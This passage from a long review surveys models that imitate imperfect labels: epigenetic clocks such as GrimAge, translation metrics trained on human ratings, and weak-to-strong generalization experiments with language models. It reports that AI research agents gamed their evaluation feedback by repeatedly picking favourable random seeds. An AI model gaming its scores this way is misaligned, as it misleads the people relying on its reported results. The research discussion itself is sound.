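GrimAge, the larger model that includes the smoking estimate, raises the same problem with proteins. Lu and colleagues tried to predict the levels of 88 blood proteins from methylation, and kept the 12 estimates that correlated with the measured levels at more than 0.35. Some of these rough estimates predicted death better than the laboratory measurements did. For the protein PAI-1, the P values were 0.00087 for the estimate and 0.074 for the measurement, although the two correlated at only 0.36.

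Timing may be part of the explanation. The Framingham researchers measured the proteins 6.6 years before they measured methylation, so the copies reflected people's health closer to death. Fidelity is also hard to interpret because Lu and colleagues used age and sex as model inputs. The copy of another protein, TIMP-1, correlated with the measured protein at 0.35 but with age at 0.90. Much of its agreement with the protein may therefore come from age, which would leave little evidence that it tracks the protein among people of the same age.

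The advantage of the copies also disappeared when Lu and colleagues combined them. They built one predictor of death from the methylation estimates and another from the measured proteins and reported pack-years. Among people of the same age, the hazard ratio for each additional year of predicted age was 1.12 with the first predictor and 1.10 with the second. The second had the stronger statistical association with death (P = 0.00000032, compared with 0.000086). Its hazard ratio was probably lower because its scores were more spread out, so one year was a smaller step relative to that spread.

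Copies that beat their originals one by one may have failed to beat them together because the copies overlap. They all come from the same methylation profile, and most of them correlate moderately or strongly with one another, much like the chatbot's scores for different traits. If each copy gains from the same general information about a person's health, combining them adds that information only once. The separate laboratory measurements and smoking reports may have less in common, so each can add more.

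Imitating the proteins and pack-years was still useful as an intermediate step. Lu and colleagues also trained a model to predict time to death directly from methylation. In validation data from about 7,000 people, its association with death was about 14 standard errors from zero, compared with 18 for GrimAge. To train the direct model, they had to select from some 450,000 methylation sites using the deaths of a small minority of the training group. For GrimAge, they first trained models on protein levels and smoking reports, which were available for almost everyone, and then needed the deaths only to weight a handful of estimates.

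### Clocks that imitate age

GrimAge is one of several *epigenetic clocks*, which estimate age or ageing from methylation. Developers trained the earliest clocks to predict chronological age. This label records the time since a person's birth with practically no error. But researchers usually want to measure biological ageing, or how far a person's body has deteriorated, and this varies among people of the same age.

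To measure it, researchers calculate *age acceleration*, the difference between a person's predicted age and the average prediction for people of the same chronological age. If a clock's average prediction for 60-year-olds is 61, a 60-year-old with a predicted age of 66 has an age acceleration of 5 years.

A model that predicted chronological age perfectly would be useless for this purpose. It would predict 70 for both a healthy 70-year-old and a frail one. Everyone's age acceleration would be zero, so it could not correlate with anything. Any information an age clock provides about health is therefore in its errors, which training is meant to eliminate. In the earlier notation, T is biological age and B is the amount by which chronological age overstates or understates it. A model that reproduces the label exactly also reproduces B, and so removes the differences between people that researchers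 want to find.

Zhang, Vallerga and colleagues (2019), in *Improved precision of epigenetic clock estimates across tissues*, tested what happens as a clock approaches this limit. They assembled 13,661 methylation samples and estimated that methylation could in principle explain nearly all the variation in age. They then trained clocks on training sets of 335 to 12,710 samples and used them to calculate age acceleration for two groups of older Scots. As the training sets grew, the clocks predicted age more accurately, and the association between age acceleration and death weakened.

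Their most accurate clock had a typical error of about two years. Its hazard ratios for death were 1.08 in one group (0.91 to 1.27) and 1.00 in the other (0.79 to 1.28). Two older, less accurate clocks, by Horvath and Hannum, had hazard ratios from 1.09 to 1.19, all statistically significant.

The result was less clear for a second statistical method. When trained on the largest samples, it gave hazard ratios of 1.20 and 1.25, at least as high as those of the older clocks, but the confidence intervals included 1. Age acceleration varied less with the accurate clocks. People within each group were almost the same age, and the standard deviation of their predicted ages was about 3 years with these clocks, compared with 6 to 7 with the Horvath clock. A one-year difference on an accurate clock may therefore still matter to health, but large differences are less common.

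A later American study shows a similar pattern, with exceptions. Mendy and Mersha (2025), in *Epigenetic age acceleration and mortality risk prediction in US adults*, followed 2,105 people aged 50 or over, of whom 998 died. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *GrimAge and GrimAge2 Age Acceleration effectively predict mortality risk*, used the same national survey and report how widely age acceleration varied. Combining the two gives an approximate hazard ratio across the middle half of the population, from the person at the 25th percentile of age acceleration to the person at the 75th:

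| Clock | Correlation with age | Hazard ratio per 5 years (95% interval) | Width of the middle half, in years | Hazard ratio across the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 0.90 | 1.19 (0.92–1.53) | 1.6 | 1.06 |
| Hannum | 0.88 | 1.14 (1.04–1.24) | 6.1 | 1.17 |
| Horvath | 0.82 | 1.11 (1.01–1.22) | 5.9 | 1.13 |
| Weidner | 0.60 | 1.02 (0.98–1.06) | 10.9 | 1.04 |
| GrimAge2 | 0.82 | 1.51 (1.33–1.70) | 6.7 | 1.74 |

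The Zhang clock follows age most closely, and its hazard ratio per five years is higher than those of the other three clocks trained on age. But five-year gaps are very rare with this clock, so the estimate is uncertain and the clock distinguishes very little between people at higher and lower risk.

A clock's errors have to reflect health to predict death, so a clock that predicts age less accurately does not necessarily predict death better. The Weidner clock, which uses only three methylation sites, has the largest errors, but they have almost no relation to mortality. The SkinBlood clock has the same correlation with age as the Hannum clock, 0.88, but its hazard ratio is only 1.03. Even errors that reflect health may not reflect ageing itself. Zhang and colleagues found that clocks trained on small samples were more sensitive to the mix of white blood cells. When they adjusted for cell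 counts, the hazard ratios of the Hannum and Horvath clocks fell, and three of the four were no longer significant.

GrimAge2 performed far better because its developers fitted its weights to time of death, as they had for the original GrimAge. Its hazard ratio of 1.51 also reflects more than what people report about their smoking, since Mendy and Mersha adjusted for smoking status and reported pack-years. The association was weaker and not significant among Hispanic participants (hazard ratio 1.29, 0.95 to 1.74).

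*DNA methylation GrimAge version 2* (Lu, Binder and colleagues, 2022) describes a second version that adds estimates of two more blood measurements. It follows age slightly less closely than the first version but predicts death slightly better. In 13,399 blood samples, its association with mortality was only about 8% stronger, measured in standard errors, although the P value fell from about 10⁻¹⁴⁴ to 10⁻¹⁶⁷. In the American survey, Zhu and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 1.07 per year for both versions.

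## Translation metrics trained on human ratings

Machine translation allows an unusually direct test of models that imitate human ratings, because researchers have scored the same translations with two human methods, one quick and one careful. The quick ratings come from WMT, a yearly conference that collects ratings of competing translation systems, and developers have trained models on them to score new translations automatically. In the careful method, professional translators mark individual errors. Their scores can serve as an outside criterion for both the quick ratings and the models.

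### How a metric learns from ratings

Translation researchers call any automatic scoring method a *metric*. Older metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, are not trained on human ratings. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a *reference*, which is usually a human translation of the same passage. chrF does the same with sequences of characters.

BLEURT and COMET each start from a language model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. BLEURT takes the translation and the reference as input, and COMET also takes the original. Their developers then trained the models to give scores close to those of WMT's raters, who since 2017 have mostly rated translations from 0 to 100. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that COMET-22, a common baseline, was trained on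 the ratings from 2017 to 2019 and one other collection. COMETKiwi was trained on the same data but uses no reference.

The ratings contain a lot of random error. In 2020, fewer than one rating per sentence, on average, passed WMT's quality checks, and different systems were rated on different documents, so a system could score well because its documents were easy. A metric avoids that problem by scoring every sentence from every system.

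### Expert error annotation as an outside criterion

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) rescored translations from the 2020 conference using a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They scored ten translations of each passage, covering 1,418 passages from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. Humans wrote three of the ten German translations and two of the ten English ones.

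Six professional translators worked on each language pair, and three of them annotated each translation. They saw the whole document, highlighted up to five errors per passage and gave each error a category and a severity. A major error usually adds 5 points to the passage's score and a minor one adds 1, though a minor punctuation error adds only 0.1. Lower scores are better. A passage with one major mistranslation and two slightly awkward phrases scores 7, and a passage too garbled to annotate scores 25.

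The original WMT raters had given only an overall score. A mix of researchers and translators rated the German translations, while crowd workers rated the English ones by comparing each with a reference translation instead of the Chinese text.

### Closer to the experts than to the ratings

Freitag and colleagues compared the metrics' average scores for each system with two sets of human judgements, the WMT ratings and MQM. Across the seven systems translating into German, the metrics' average correlation was 0.54 with the WMT ratings and 0.88 with MQM. Across the eight translating into English, it was 0.32 with the WMT ratings and 0.55 with MQM. Almost every metric also matched the MQM ranking better than the WMT ratings did.

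The table gives average rank correlations (Kendall's tau), each the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last row is calculated from the published system averages.

| | German: WMT ratings | German: MQM | English: WMT ratings | English: MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| BLEU, chrF and similar untrained metrics | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
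| All metrics, with human translations added | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| WMT ratings themselves | – | 0.33 | – | 0.29 |

A developer who knew only the WMT ratings would have thought the metrics much worse than they were. For German, the WMT ratings correlate with MQM at about 0.62, and the metrics correlate with it at 0.88. If the ratings and the metrics departed from MQM in unrelated ways, they would correlate with each other at 0.62 × 0.88 ≈ 0.54, which is what Freitag and colleagues observed. The metrics therefore seem to share little of the ratings' error.

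For English, the same calculation gives 0.28 × 0.55 ≈ 0.15, but the observed correlation was 0.32. The crowd workers and most of the metrics compared translations with a reference, so they may have made some of the same errors. The untrained metrics agreed better with the crowd workers than with the experts, which fits this explanation. But with only eight systems, the difference could also be due to chance.

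Random error probably accounts for much of the ratings' poor performance. Freitag and colleagues estimate that reaching a rank correlation of 0.9 with the full MQM ranking takes about 950 expert annotations per system for German and 3,700 for English. WMT had roughly 670 and 1,700 ratings per system, from less careful raters.

None of this shows that imitating the ratings helped, because for German, BLEU, chrF and similar metrics also matched MQM much better than the ratings did, and those metrics are not trained on ratings. Dawes's random weights raised the same problem for models of clinicians.

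Separate figures for each metric are more informative. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) reanalysed part of the 2020 data using *soft pairwise accuracy*. For each pair of systems, a statistical test gives one p-value from the metric's scores and another from the standard's, and the metric's accuracy falls in proportion to the difference between the two p-values. A perfect metric scores 100, and guessing scores roughly 50.

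| Metric | Learned from ratings? | German | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT (version 0.2) | Yes | 86.8 | 72.6 |
| COMET | Yes | 71.1 | 56.0 |
| YiSi-1 | No | 48.8 | 52.7 |
| chrF | No | 49.9 | 47.7 |
| BLEU (sentence version) | No | 44.4 | 50.5 |

Proietti and colleagues used nine translations for each language pair. These probably include human translations, because Freitag and colleagues' metrics also scored nine once human translations were added. On such a set, the WMT ratings order about 56% to 61% of the translation pairs as MQM does for German, and 50% for English. The two measures are not quite the same, but BLEURT seems clearly more valid than the ratings, and COMET probably somewhat more valid. YiSi-1 uses a language model to compare word meanings but is not trained on ratings. Its poor result suggests that BLEURT and COMET do well partly because they were trained on ratings.

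The result for English depends on which human ratings are used as the standard, though. When Proietti and colleagues replaced MQM with one set of professional translators' ratings on a scale from 0 to 6, BLEURT scored 60.5, lower than BLEU at 65.7 and COMET at 68.6.

### Human translations reverse the result

When Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the machine output, the metrics' average rank correlation with MQM fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for English. The experts had ranked every human translation above every machine translation.

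A fall this large means the metrics usually ranked the new pairs in the wrong order. Adding two human translations to seven machine systems creates 15 new pairs. For the average to fall to 0.12, the metrics must have ranked only about 3 of them correctly. For English, they must have ranked fewer than 1 in 8 correctly.

One explanation is that a trained metric is valid only for the kind of text it learned from. WMT mainly collects ratings of machine output, where unusual wording is often a sign of a mistake, so a metric that penalises it will usually be right. But skilled human translators depart from the literal wording on purpose, so the same penalty lowers the scores of good translations.

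The raters' scores may also have trained the metrics to favor literal translations. Linguists produced one of the ten German translations, a free paraphrase, by rewording an existing translation as much as possible. WMT's raters ranked it last, while the experts ranked it third, ahead of every machine system.

Training cannot be the whole explanation, because the averages include metrics that were not trained on ratings. These metrics reward overlap with a reference translation, so a good translation that uses different words scores poorly. The table of individual metrics also suggests that BLEURT evaluated human translations much better than chrF did.

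The 2026 study *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* asked readers to choose between human and machine translations, and compared their choices with scores from metrics that use no reference translation. The rank correlation was −0.32 for COMETKiwi and between −0.08 and −0.22 for MetricX, another trained metric. When readers clearly agreed, they usually preferred the human translation, while the metrics scored the machine translation higher.

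### Human annotators ranked beside metrics

A metric's agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing how well another person would score. Proietti and colleagues therefore used one set of expert annotations as the standard and ranked other human annotators alongside the metrics on seven test sets from 2020 to 2024. They made sure that nobody contributed to more than one of the annotation sets being compared.

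In 2020, second and third sets of MQM annotations ranked highest. By 2022 they no longer had a clear lead. For English to German, a version of MetricX scored 94.9 and the two extra sets scored 94.5 and 92.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. For English to Spanish in 2024, several metrics ranked above a human annotator who had used a simpler procedure.

The best comparison for imitation is between metrics trained on ratings from 0 to 100 and people who give such ratings, with MQM as the criterion for both. For English to German in 2022, a version of COMET from 2020 scored 91.3 and the human ratings 66.6. But those ratings were exceptionally poor, barely better than BLEU at 65.0. In the other three comparisons the results were close:

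| Test set | COMET | Human ratings from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, 2022 | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| English to German, 2023 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 87.2 | 86.3 |

COMET therefore seems about as valid as a fresh set of the ratings it imitates, and more valid when those ratings are careless.

Proietti and colleagues warn against concluding that metrics now score translations as well as people do. Some of the annotations may be poor, and one test set had only 145 passages. The translations may also have been too easy to compare. In 2024, a metric given only the translation, without the original or a reference, ranked level with the human annotator, even though it could assess only how well the text read, not whether it was accurate.

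### Does the standard favour metrics trained on it?

Proietti and colleagues ask whether a metric that ranks above a human annotator evaluates translations better or only matches the standard's scoring patterns more closely. They also tested other standards, so their results can be used to check for this bias. The table compares their 2023 English-to-German results on the same 376 passages, using either MQM or ratings from 0 to 100 as the standard.

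| Evaluator | Learned from | Standard: MQM | Standard: ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | Ratings and MQM | 94.6 | 87.8 |
| MetricX-23 | Ratings and MQM | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| COMET | Ratings | 94.4 | 92.8 |
| COMETKiwi | Ratings | 92.3 | 94.8 |
| BLEU | – | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Another set of MQM annotations | – | 97.1 | 94.2 |

When metrics are judged against the ratings, XCOMET, which was trained to find MQM errors, loses almost 7 points, while COMETKiwi gains 2.5. Both changes are consistent with a standard that favours metrics trained on the same kind of labels. Training labels cannot explain every change, however, because COMET was trained on the same ratings as COMETKiwi and loses 1.6 points.

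A metric's ranking can depend on which MQM annotators it is compared with. BLEURT scored 93.4 against one set of MQM annotations and 97.1 against another, which moved it from the second group of evaluators to the top group. Proietti and colleagues also cite a metric that reached exceptionally high agreement because its developers had optimised it to match the individual raters.

Standards can also favour one aspect of quality. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that WMT's usual evaluation gives more weight to adequacy (whether a translation keeps the meaning) than to fluency. A large version of COMETKiwi clearly beat a version of MetricX under that evaluation, but lost to it when the researchers balanced the two aspects. Developers who choose whichever metric scores best will therefore pass on the standard's bias, even if they never train on its labels.

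A trained metric can also have biases that careful judges do not share. *Penalizing Length* (2025) used pairs of translations of the same text, one shorter and one longer, that two professional annotators had independently judged equal. Trained metrics still penalised the longer version, though less when they had a reference. They may have learned this from MQM, which adds up the errors in a passage and so tends to give longer passages worse scores.

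MQM annotations also contain errors, some of which come from haste. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, cite median annotation times of 49 seconds per passage for MQM and 34 seconds for Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler procedure in which annotators mark errors and then give a score from 0 to 100. In their study, 13 expert linguists who annotated English–Russian translations without time pressure took a median of 6.3 minutes and found 4.7 errors per passage, compared with 0.65 in WMT's ESA annotations of the same material.

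The experts' rankings also depended on how Popov and colleagues combined the experts' judgements. The human translation came third of eight when the researchers counted errors by the MQM formula, but narrowly first when they averaged the experts' scores for accuracy and fluency. A metric could therefore look better or worse at judging human translations depending on which of these two careful standards researchers use.

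### The 2025 and 2026 evaluations

At WMT in 2025, untrained metrics did better than most of the trained ones. Lavie and colleagues tested metrics on 16 language pairs, with longer and deliberately difficult texts. Across the 14 pairs that had references, the untrained metric chrF had a soft pairwise accuracy of 78.9, compared with 71.1 for MetricX-25, 70.9 for COMET-22 and 52.6 for COMETKiwi. For most of these pairs, human annotators used ESA, which ends in a score from 0 to 100. COMET did poorly even though it was trained on ratings with a similar scale.

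One cause was that some developers had tuned their translation systems to score well on these metrics. Such a system can learn to produce output that the metric scores too highly, which makes the metric less valid for that system. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that developers were unlikely to have tuned this way, COMET-22 rose from 70.9 to 77.0 and MetricX-25 from 71.1 to 75.6, while chrF hardly changed. Tuning therefore explains most of COMET-22's deficit, but COMETKiwi reached only 55.1 on the same systems.

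*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) ranked the systems by automatic metrics and warned that this might favour systems that use quality metrics to choose among several candidate translations.

Unfamiliar output may be another cause. Some systems translated into the wrong dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified disastrous translations, using a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. For Serbian, a second human annotator scored 86%, COMET-22 42% and chrF 17%. Since chrF is not trained on ratings, learning from ratings was not the only reason that metrics missed such failures.

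In 2025, the highest scores for ranking translation systems came from large language models that were prompted rather than trained on ratings, with GPT-4.1 reaching 84.9. The subtitle of the 2026 findings, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), describes compact open models as "competitive quality evaluators". Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues likewise report in *CompactQE* that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters match human judgements of whole systems better than traditional trained metrics do.

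The human standard changed again when WMT (2026) announced that it would judge metrics against *contrastive* ESA scores, for which annotators see several translations of the same text side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this method on English–Japanese translations in *Contrastive ESA*. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the average time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds. The average disagreement between annotators fell from 20 to 17 points out of 100, though much of the noise remained.

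WMT's 2026 references are machine translations that people have corrected or that an automatic process has selected and reviewed. Metrics that use these references may favour systems similar to those that produced them. Human references are no longer reliably better than machine translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that the human reference came first in none of WMT's 2024 MQM evaluations, and that annotators found errors in 19% to 87% of its passages. It also tested eight metrics on references with wrong names inserted. None detected the errors, and the errors reversed the order of up to 8 of 36 pairs of systems.

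## Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

Translation researchers had to pay professionals for a careful second opinion on each sentence. Where a task has known answers and the instrument is itself a small model, the same comparison costs almost nothing. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran this experiment at OpenAI with language models that had already learned from large amounts of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Each task involved three models:

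1. A small model, the *supervisor*, learns the task from correct answers and then labels new examples.
2. A larger model, the *student*, learns the task from those labels alone.
3. A copy of the larger model learns the task from correct answers. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*.

All three then take the same test, marked against correct answers. The supervisor is the instrument, the student is the imitating model, and the correct answers are the outside criterion. Burns and colleagues wanted to know whether people could train AI systems more capable than themselves, so the small model stands in for a human supervisor. Their models came from the GPT-4 family, and the computing power used to pretrain them spanned seven orders of magnitude.

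### How much of the gap the student closes

The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

recovered share = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A share above zero means the student is more valid than the instrument it imitates.

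| Task | What the models predict | Recovered share with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Yes-or-no answers to questions about science, ethics, sentiment and so on | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some students only slightly larger than their supervisor |
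| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot answers people preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of sizes. But in chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the performance gap with a given supervisor. Some students trained on labels from very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model had before any training on puzzles.

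In reward modelling, the "correct answers" are human preferences, which are themselves the scores of an instrument. A gain on this task therefore shows only closer agreement with the people who compared the responses.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues also measured how often students gave the same answer as their supervisors. With ordinary training, this agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can happen only if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes.

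Suppose that on a yes-or-no task the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student is right 76% of the time, and they agree on 85% of questions. Then both are right on 65.5% of questions and both are wrong on 19.5%. The student repeated about two thirds of the supervisor's mistakes (19.5 out of 30), corrected the other third, and made new mistakes on 4.5% of questions.

Larger students repeated fewer of the weaker model's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models find it hard to fit the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. They expect that, with unlimited data, ordinary training would end with the student imitating the weaker model perfectly and a recovered share of zero.

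Signs of this appeared within single training runs. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell. In reward modelling, this happened even before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping when accuracy peaked raised the recovered share by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 in reward modelling, but finding the peak requires correct answers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues in which the student's advantage also disappeared as the number of teacher-labelled examples grew.

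To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a *confidence loss*, which mixes the supervisor's label with the student's current answer. The student's answer made up as much as 75% of the mixture for the largest students. At that weight, if the supervisor gives a statement a 60% chance of being true and the student currently judges it false, the training target becomes 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 0% = 15%.

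With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median recovered share on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students repeated far fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had learned from, so its validity exceeded its fidelity. The method was slightly harmful for smaller students. It also relied on knowing that about half of the statements in each dataset were true.

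A student's own answers are a good guide only if they are mostly right. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to supervise a model with 14 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Supervisor | Ordinary student | Student with confidence loss | Student with selected labels | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
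| SciQ (science) | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss made the student worse than its supervisor. With a better supervisor, which was right 78.9% of the time, the loss raised the recovered share from 18% to 33%.

The "selected labels" come from a method proposed by Lang and colleagues. The student first learns to estimate how likely it is to answer a question correctly, using correct answers from another dataset. It then trains on its own answers where that likelihood is high, and elsewhere on the supervisor's labels, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The method therefore uses a little outside evidence that ordinary imitation does not.

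### What pretraining contributes

A student cannot learn information from its labels that they do not contain. The usual explanation for its higher accuracy is that it already learned most of what the task requires during pretraining, and the labels only indicate which part of that knowledge to use.

Several of Burns and colleagues' results support this. On many language tasks, the largest models did about as well after seeing five correctly answered examples in a prompt as after full training on correct answers. Another test used a *linear probe*, which predicts the answer from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. A probe trained on correct answers was right 72% of the time on average. Training the whole model on the supervisor's flawed labels before training the probe raised this to 78%, because it made the right answers easier to read from the activations. A model trained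 entirely on correct answers reached 82%.

Reward modelling also improved when the student was first given extra training in predicting the text of the chatbot answers, without information about which ones people preferred. This raised the recovered share by 10 to 20 percentage points.

One objection is that the pretraining text probably contained many of the answers, for example in online discussions of school science. People supervising a model more capable than themselves could not count on that. Burns and colleagues therefore ran a test with image models that had learned only from unlabelled pictures. The supervisor, an older image classifier called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, recovering 58% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. Another reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering 42%.

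Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of the explanation for small artificial networks. Each task depends on one direction in the space of possible inputs. Pretraining has narrowed the search to a smaller subspace that contains this direction, and training on the supervisor's labels then finds it. If the full space has 10,000 dimensions and the subspace has 100, this training takes roughly 100^1.5 = 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Without the subspace, any method would need at least on the order of 10,000.

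The proof assumes that nearly all training inputs lie in the right subspace and that the supervisor is already quite accurate. It guarantees only that the student's error will be no higher than the supervisor's. It therefore explains how labels can easily elicit existing knowledge, but not why students surpass their supervisors.

### Newer ways to use weak labels

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report recovering much more of the gap on chat preferences than Burns and colleagues did, using a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

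One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, estimates how likely each label is to be wrong by using Bayes's rule to combine the supervisor's confidence with the student's own predictions. Like the confidence loss, it works only if those predictions contain useful information. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise, because the model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. A different method, which relied heavily on the student's initial answers, also worked for checking mathematics but failed on code, where those answers were much worse.

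The agents also had feedback that a supervisor of a more capable model would lack. They could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive the recovered share, which depends on those labels. They used this feedback to choose between methods, and some exploited it by repeatedly selecting favourable random seeds. The 97% figure is therefore good evidence that the student had the necessary knowledge, but weaker evidence that the agents could have found a method for eliciting it with weak labels alone.

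Most of these tasks involve choosing between two answers. When a student instead learns to write from a weaker model, it usually learns to match that model's probabilities for each next word. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that a student scores best on this objective by writing exactly like the weaker model, or like a target derived from it. The paper's alternative method uses the change that training produced in the weaker model to adjust the size of the student's learning steps. The student then learns in the same direction without aiming to copy the weaker model's behaviour.

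*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested ordinary matching and a modified method on a student that learned only mathematics from a small expert model. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the student's score rose from 38.9% to 54.4% with ordinary matching and to 56.5% with the modified method. The expert scored 51.8%, so the student outscored the model it imitated even with ordinary matching. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, ordinary matching lowered the student's score from 26.3% to 25.9%, close to the expert's 26.0%, while the modified method raised it to 27.0%. The IFBench differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

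### Supervisors whose errors are easy to predict

Whether an error counts as random or systematic depends on the student, because a more capable student can predict more of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial supervisors on science questions. When the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors and was hardly more accurate. When they instead flipped correct labels at random to produce the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the first supervisor's labels, the student roughly matched that supervisor's accuracy before the flips, so it had removed the random error and kept the systematic error.

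They also made imitation trivially easy on the original language tasks by adding a sentence to each question that stated the supervisor's label. The average recovered share fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

Human supervisors may be closer to this last case than to the small models in the main experiments. Language models learn from text that people wrote, including their misconceptions, so a strong model may be able to predict human errors well. It could then learn to answer as a person would, even when it could give a better answer. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their main results may be too optimistic for this reason. A strong model should still average out the human supervisors' random errors.

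People's errors are also likely to be concentrated in hard cases. Burns and colleagues trained chess models on correct solutions to easy puzzles only. The models improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. Removing the errors from easy cases may therefore do little to improve a model's performance on hard ones.

Problems also arise when the supervisor labels unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used a supervisor trained on ordinary photographs to label distorted ones. The student trained on those labels was less accurate than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion.

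Their remedy uses several supervisors. The student first learns from the examples on which all the supervisors agree, and then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate one, without being told which one that was. But Li and Cai prove that disagreements between supervisors cannot reveal an error that they all share. In the main version of the method, the supervisors differ only in the random starting point of their training, so they may well share errors. Because students filter out some errors, weighting supervisors by accuracy can also be far from the best choice.

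### Reward models tested on other preference data

Burns and colleagues trained and tested their reward models on the same collection of preferences. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, checked whether students keep their advantage on preferences supplied by other people or other models. They paired a Llama model of 1 billion parameters with one of 8 billion, and a Qwen model of 1.7 billion with one of 8 billion. Three of their datasets concern helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback), and three concern harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL).

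Each student was trained on its supervisor's labels for one dataset and then tested on all three datasets of that type. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the student was than its supervisor after ordinary training. Gains on the other two datasets are given in the order those datasets appear in the table.

| Trained on | Llama: same dataset | Llama: other two | Qwen: same dataset | Qwen: other two |
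|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | 1.46, 4.80 | −3.06 | −0.04, 0.17 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.13 | 4.59, 4.98 | 0.45 | 5.57, 5.15 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.74 | 5.79, 0.60 | −0.41 | 3.61, 1.37 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 3.09 | 1.97, 0.00 | 1.48 | 2.05, 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.91 | 2.65, 2.26 | 0.82 | 1.35, 1.85 |
| RAIL | 1.03 | 2.44, 2.04 | −0.51 | 1.53, 1.72 |

Le and colleagues conclude that success on the training dataset can hide failure on other datasets. For example, the Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless gained 3.09 points on that dataset and nothing on RAIL. With the confidence loss, it gained 3.26 points on Anthropic Harmless but fell 0.31 points below its supervisor on RAIL. The Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss gained 1.23 points on that dataset and lost 0.39 on Anthropic Harmless.

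However, these cases are not typical of the table. After ordinary training, the average gain over the supervisor was about 1.2 points on the same dataset and 2.4 points on the others. The larger problem is that both student and supervisor do badly on unfamiliar preferences. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 correctly judged 75.7% of the pairs in HelpSteer3 but only 54.4% of those in Anthropic Helpful. Its supervisor scored 53.0% there, and guessing would give 50%.

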